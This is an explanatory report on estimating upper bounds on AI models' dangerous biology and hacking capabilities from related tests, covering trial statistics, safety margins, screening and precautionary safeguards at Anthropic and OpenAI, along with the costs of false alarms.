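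The trials must also be independent. If evaluators run ten tasks 30 times each, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the 300 runs provide only about as much information as ten trials. The upper limit is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Developers' reports often make it hard to count independent trials and successes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result from repeated attempts at one task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Readers can't treat either count as a number of independent trials. A model may also have succeeded despite a reported score of 0 percent, since one success in 300 attempts rounds to zero.

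#### Attackers who keep trying

A limit on the risk from one attempt does not limit the risk from repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure.

Suppose a misuse task has two stages, the success rate at each is 1 percent per try, and an attacker can make 100 tries in total. With the same test results, the chance of completing both stages is about 1 percent if every failure sends the attacker back to the start and about 26 percent if the attacker keeps the progress from the first stage.

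Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can extend their guarantee to attackers who change their approach as they go, but only if no attacker has a higher chance of success at any stage than the model had in the test. They note that the test doesn't check this assumption.

### When some attempts bypass the related skill

So far, the 1 percent limit applies only to the related task. It carries over to the misuse task if the misuse always needs the related skill and is at least as hard. Now suppose that up to 5 percent of misuse attempts could succeed by a route that doesn't need the related skill. The limit on the misuse rate is then the sum of the two:

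limit on misuse = limit on the related task + share of attempts that could succeed another way

With 300 failures, this is 1 + 5 = 6 percent. The table shows what happens with more trials.

| Independent trials, all failures | 95% limit on the related task | Limit on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

The limit on misuse can't fall below 5 percent, however many trials the evaluators run, because the related task provides no information about the other route. To get below 5 percent, they would have to test that route separately or show that it succeeds less often. Even 6 percent may be too high. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 6 percent chance each time has a 46 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

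#### Doubt about the premise is a different number

The 5 percent in this example means that at most one misuse attempt in 20 succeeds without the related skill, not that the ordering premise has a 5 percent chance of being false.

Suppose the evaluator accepts the 6 percent limit but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, perhaps because a tool that attackers already have makes the related skill unnecessary. The evaluator should report the two numbers separately rather than add them to get a limit of 26 percent, because if the reasoning is wrong, the model might succeed in nearly every attempt.

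Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions are right 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent describes how far to trust the forecaster and is separate from the forecast, even if the forecast is itself a probability.

Barrett and colleagues applied this idea to a small part of the template by Goemans and colleagues. All seven components of that part had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, an evaluator would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, assuming the doubts are independent. By the same calculation, an evaluator would need about 99 percent confidence in each of the five premises of an upper bound. With 90 percent confidence in each premise, confidence in the bound is 59 percent.

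An evaluator can strengthen a conclusion by supporting it with several separate arguments, a possibility that Barrett and colleagues also raise. Suppose a model fails two different tasks, and the evaluator is 80 percent sure that each is necessary for the misuse. If the doubts are independent, the chance that neither task is necessary is 4 percent. In practice, one unexpected route to the misuse might avoid both tasks, so the true figure would be higher.

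Pairs of harmless tasks can also help test the ordering premise, which is that a model that fails the easier task will fail the harder one too. If evaluators found 59 independent cases where a model failed the supposedly easier task, and it also failed the harder one every time, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of exceptions would be 5 percent, at least for pairs of that kind.

### How long a bound lasts

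A model that fails today may succeed later with better tools or training, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing a model after release or forecast how its abilities will grow. They also recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model fails tasks well below the dangerous level. For example, a developer might find that a model can do the second-easiest version of a hacking task but none of the harder ones.

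The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view of the cyber template. It considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold for stricter safeguards. Near the threshold, a small improvement in elicitation could overturn the result.

Developers who publish a model's weights need the widest margin. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline, because others can copy and redistribute it. The Singapore Consensus puts the best models with published weights only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. An inability argument for a model with published weights has to allow for all the tools and training that people might later add.

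### Why easy tasks give loose bounds

A distantly related task can still support a valid upper bound if it is clearly much easier than the misuse task. One example from the U.S. AI Safety Institute is a set of general science questions designed to be much easier than making a new discovery without human help. The two tasks differ in many ways, but a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to make the discovery.

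Such a bound is loose because the evaluator knows that the misuse is harder than the related task but doesn't know how much harder. Suppose a model finds the security flaw in 30 of 300 short pieces of code. The 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is about 13 percent. If real attacks are always harder, the same limit applies to them. Their true success rate might be zero, in which case the limit overstates the danger, but this is acceptable if 13 percent is low enough for the decision at hand.

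"Plainly easier" has to mean easier for models, not just for people. The premise is most convincing when the model fails a wide range of easy tasks even after evaluators have tried seriously to elicit its abilities. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For such a model, Barnett and Thiergart's claim that failure is never strong evidence of inability seems too sweeping.

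The bound becomes useless once models pass the easy task. If a later model finds the flaw in 285 of the 300 pieces of code, the upper limit rises to about 97 percent, which is too high to show whether the model can carry out real attacks. The online post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the same imbalance in biology, where a model that fails the tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The strongest models now outscore specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so evaluators can no longer use failure on it to show that these models are safe.

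A commenter on the post suggests tests at several levels of danger, so that a model which passes one can still fail the next. This would restore an upper bound for a while. But each new test has to be harder than the last, and evaluators can be less sure that a test is still easier than the misuse task as it gets closer to that task in difficulty.

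## Which decisions can tolerate a large error

An error in judging a model's capability does no harm if the developer would have made the same decision without it. An evaluator should therefore find out what the decision is and how large an error would change it before asking for more accuracy.

### When a wide range settles the choice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards that cost 1, in any unit, and would prevent the harm completely. If the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, the loss is 100. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100 × p without safeguards and 1 with them. Safeguards are worth adding when p exceeds

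cost of safeguards ÷ loss from a missed danger = 1 ÷ 100 = 1 percent

Suppose results on a related task put p between 5 and 40 percent. That range is 35 points wide, but every value in it is above 1 percent, so the developer should add safeguards. For another model, better evidence puts p between 0.2 and 5 percent. This range is only about 5 points wide, but it includes values on both sides of 1 percent, so it doesn't settle whether to add safeguards.

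This difference determines whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose a closer test would show that p for the second model is either 0.2 or 5 percent, with equal probability. Without the test, the developer should go by the average, 2.6 percent, and use safeguards, at a loss of 1. If the test shows 0.2 percent, the developer can skip the safeguards and accept an expected loss of 0.2 instead. Testing therefore lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.6, so the test is worth up to 0.4. For the first model, a test that narrowed the range would be worth nothing.

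A developer who can't run the closer test may be able to compromise with a limited release. Suppose this brings a fixed loss of 0.3 and prevents 80 percent of the harm. If the probability of harm is between 0.2 and 5 percent, the limited release's expected loss is at most 0.3 more than that of the best option. Over the same range, full safeguards could be up to 0.8 worse than the best option, and no safeguards up to 4 worse.

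The answer also depends on which action the developer is considering. If withholding the model altogether costs 20, it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 20 percent, so the range from 5 to 40 percent no longer shows whether to do it. Results from the same related task can therefore justify cheap safeguards without justifying withholding the model.

To release the model without safeguards, the developer needs the whole range to be below 1 percent, so an error of one percentage point can change the decision. In the first example, the lower end could be almost five times too high without changing it. The range also has to reflect the full uncertainty, and experts' ranges are often too narrow.

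### Screening with cheap tests

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which may show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or point to a possible risk, developers should move on to more costly and precise tests.

Suppose a cheap test costs $1 per model, a closer test costs $20, and ten of 100 models are dangerous. Giving every model the closer test would cost $2,000. If the cheap test flags all ten dangerous models and half of the 90 harmless ones, only 55 models need the closer test, and the total cost of both tests is $1,200.

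The screening test wrongly flagged 45 models, but the follow-up test, which is closer to the misuse task, corrects those mistakes. If the screening test misses a dangerous model, nobody tests that model again. A screening test can therefore be useful even if it raises many false alarms, but a result that clears a model has to meet all the conditions for an upper bound on the model's capability.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its tests for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from May 2025. "Rule-out" evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, while "rule-in" evaluations are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of the tests were rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

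Screening works less well for the strongest models. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that models scored near the maximum on most of the public ones. A high score can't rule out dangerous capability, so the cheap test saves money mainly on smaller models.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody has shown

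A developer can also apply safeguards just because the evidence doesn't rule out a danger. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained, for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one.

#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. This level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary, since the company had not determined that the model needed this level.

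The clearest numbers came from an exercise in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

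Both models were below the limit, but Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4 and considered Opus 4 too close to rule out. The spread of the scores, which Anthropic reports as 11 to 13 points, supports treating them differently. If these figures are standard deviations among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift is roughly 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4 and 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4. Under those assumptions, the trial rules out an uplift of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

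The exercise was only a written test, and Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. The company relied on other evidence, including long virology tasks that the model did on a computer and three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists. The specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but outside testers found that it still performed poorly in other key parts.

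Ho and Berg conclude that such tests are not strong evidence that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. Both judgements can be right, because the probability that a model is dangerous may be well above the level that justifies safeguards even when the evidence is too weak to show that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help for more sophisticated groups such as state weapons programmes. That conclusion needed stronger evidence because it justified leaving safeguards out. Anthropic relied on further questioning by experts and on computational and creative biology tasks that the model couldn't do consistently. In September 2026, it again separated two levels, finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical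 and biological weapons but not its CB-2 threshold.

#### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, SecureBio also ran external biology tests on the system and tried to get harmful help from it.

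Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X (quoted in Fortune, 2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

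#### From suspicion to finding

A precautionary classification can also be the first step towards a firmer one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI based this judgement on internal evaluations of hacking and of long coding tasks, and on experts' assessments.

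On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The second claim needed better evidence than the first. Success on short puzzles would have been enough reason not to rule out the ability OpenAI described, but only tests close to real attacks, such as Irregular's tests on real software, could show that the model had it. OpenAI didn't have to wait for the second conclusion before tightening its controls, since a false alarm in August would have meant some weeks of extra precautions.

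### Ranking models

Some decisions require only a comparison between models. An evaluator with time for one laboratory trial may have to choose which of three models to test, or a developer may want to know whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes these relative judgements from absolute judgements of how well a model would do at the misuse itself.

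Comparisons between models can tolerate a large error if it affects every model equally. Suppose a related task overstates each model's success rate at the misuse task by 30 points, and each estimate also has a typical model-specific error of 5 points. An evaluator who takes a single score at face value will be wrong by about 30 points. When the evaluator compares two models, the 30 points cancel out, and the typical error in the estimated difference is 5 × √2, or about 7 points. If one model is truly 10 points better than the other, the evaluator will rank them correctly about 92 percent of the time, assuming the model-specific errors are normal and independent.

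Errors that differ between models don't cancel when comparing them. If one developer removed hazardous material from the training data and another didn't, ordinary biology scores could rank their models wrongly. A test that is too easy can also hide a real difference, as Irregular's short challenges did for Sol and Astra.

Some rules already rely on comparisons between models. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign. It exempts a model from the security commitments if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Signatories also don't have to give outside evaluators free access to a model that counts as similarly safe to another model, or safer.

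An evaluator can draw an absolute conclusion from a ranking only with a reference model whose danger is already known. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged to be sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold. Deloitte's specialists found that Sonnet 4 performed similarly, which helped clear Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did clearly better, so Anthropic couldn't clear it in the same way.

Clearing a new model because it is only slightly better than the last becomes risky when developers do it repeatedly. A later model can cross the threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which looks alarming. Comparing every new model with the same old reference model avoids this, provided new models don't already score near the test's maximum.

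### How wide a safety margin should be

A developer can allow for error by setting a stricter limit than the one that matters. The distance between the two limits is a safety margin. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says this margin covers uncertainty in both the capability tests and the estimates of risk, including what attackers may learn after release.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* agree to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Signatories must give details of the margin to the EU's AI Office and describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The measure that introduces the margin requires it to be appropriate for the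 risk but doesn't specify its size.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was more specific in an example protocol it published in 2024. The protocol concerned AI systems that act on their own, including on behalf of a criminal. METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they took people, with each level four times as long as the one before. It then added up a model's average success rate at each level to get a total, L, and converted this to a length of time:

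H = 4^L ÷ 60 hours

A model with success rates of 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent at the first five levels, and zero after that, has an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. Evaluators would then raise the score to allow for better elicitation or further training, and compare the result with a limit. If a 95 percent confidence interval for the model's performance included the limit, they would run more tests or treat the model as above the limit.

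METR didn't think it could defend a full set of limits, but it offered one that it called very conservative. It thought a model with H below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The strongest models passed that limit long ago. When a model reached a limit, METR often preferred pausing to develop better tests over adding expensive safeguards against a risk that might not exist.

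#### Why the margin grows as tasks diverge

The statistics of correlated tasks show how quickly the margin has to grow. Suppose a model is dangerous if its misuse score is more than one standard deviation above average. As in the first example, the developer will do without safeguards only if the probability of danger is at most 1 percent. If r is the correlation between the two tasks and the errors are normal, the highest related score that clears a model is

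x = [1 − 2.33 × √(1 − r²)] ÷ r

The safety margin is the distance between this score and the dangerous level of 1.

| Correlation r | Highest score that clears a model | Safety margin | Share of models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 61% |
| 0.8 | −0.49 | 1.49 | 31% |
| 0.5 | −2.03 | 3.03 | 2% |
| 0.2 | −6.40 | 7.40 | Practically none |

About 84 percent of the models in this example are harmless. A test closely related to the misuse task would clear most of them, but one whose correlation with it is 0.5 would clear hardly any. A result on a distantly related task can still be a reason for precaution, but it is almost useless for clearing a model when the margin for error is wide enough to be safe.

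The calculation is suitable for capabilities that some existing models already have. If dangerous performance were extremely rare among earlier models, the formula could classify a model as safe mostly because those models were harmless, which is a poor reason to trust a new kind of model.

#### Whether anyone has measured it

None of these three documents gives a formula for calculating the margin from the measured error between related tasks and misuse tasks. METR comes closest, because evaluators could base their adjustment on its rough estimates of how much a score rises with better elicitation. But weak elicitation is a different source of error, and a model that has reached its best possible score on a related task may still do better at the misuse task. Ho and Berg write that it is unclear where Anthropic's uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 came from.

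The code refers to the past accuracy of similar assessments, which evaluators could use to set the margin. They could calibrate on pairs of harmless tasks and make the margin large enough to cover all but the rarest errors they find. They would also need to know what level of capability is dangerous, because the margin is measured from that level. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* quotes OpenAI as saying, after a study of biological risk, that it was difficult to turn quantitative results into a meaningfully calibrated threshold.

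### What false alarms cost

The first example gave safeguards a cost of 1, but real costs are harder to measure. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate work. Anthropic calls such mistakes inevitable, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Organisations that have an established relationship with Anthropic can apply for exemptions after the company has checked their legitimacy and security. A large institute can probably meet these conditions more easily than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country.

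Restrictions on hacking ability also affect defenders. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company outside that group can't use those capabilities to find flaws in its own systems before criminals do. If a developer delays a release to run more tests, everyone who would have used the model loses some of its benefits, including people with no interest in biology or hacking.

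Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers less attentive. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of a million legitimate requests and correctly flags nine of ten malicious ones, reviewers receive 5,009 requests, of which only about one in 557 is malicious. A reviewer may well stop reading carefully after a few hundred harmless cases.

The same can happen with classifications of whole models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary biology rating as ChatGPT agent and again said that it lacked definitive evidence. If every leading model gets the rating, the public can no longer use it to judge which model deserves more concern. If no disaster happens, people may also take that as proof that the warnings were wrong, even though the safeguards or luck could explain it.

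Those who favour precaution reply that a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than all these false alarms. Suppose each of 20 models has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, safeguards cost 1 unit per model, and a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units. Safeguards for all 20 models cost 20 units, while the expected loss without them is 100 units. The policy is still right even though, on average, 19 of the 20 alarms are false. False alarms are also easier to correct, because a developer can remove an unneeded filter but cannot reverse a pandemic.

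This is a strong reply when the safeguards are narrow and cause little loss. It is weaker when they delay medical research or keep useful tools from defenders, which can also lead to deaths. If safeguarding each model causes a loss of 10 instead of 1, protecting all 20 models causes a loss of 200, twice the expected loss from leaving them alone. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the decision because they put different values on the harm the safeguards prevent and the benefits they take away.

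Precautions can also be hard to remove. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. To do so safely, it would need an upper bound on the model's capability, which a distantly related task can rarely provide. A developer who adds safeguards based on a loose inference should therefore start planning tests closer to the actual misuse right away. Otherwise, the safeguards may stay in place only because nobody has the evidence to remove them.
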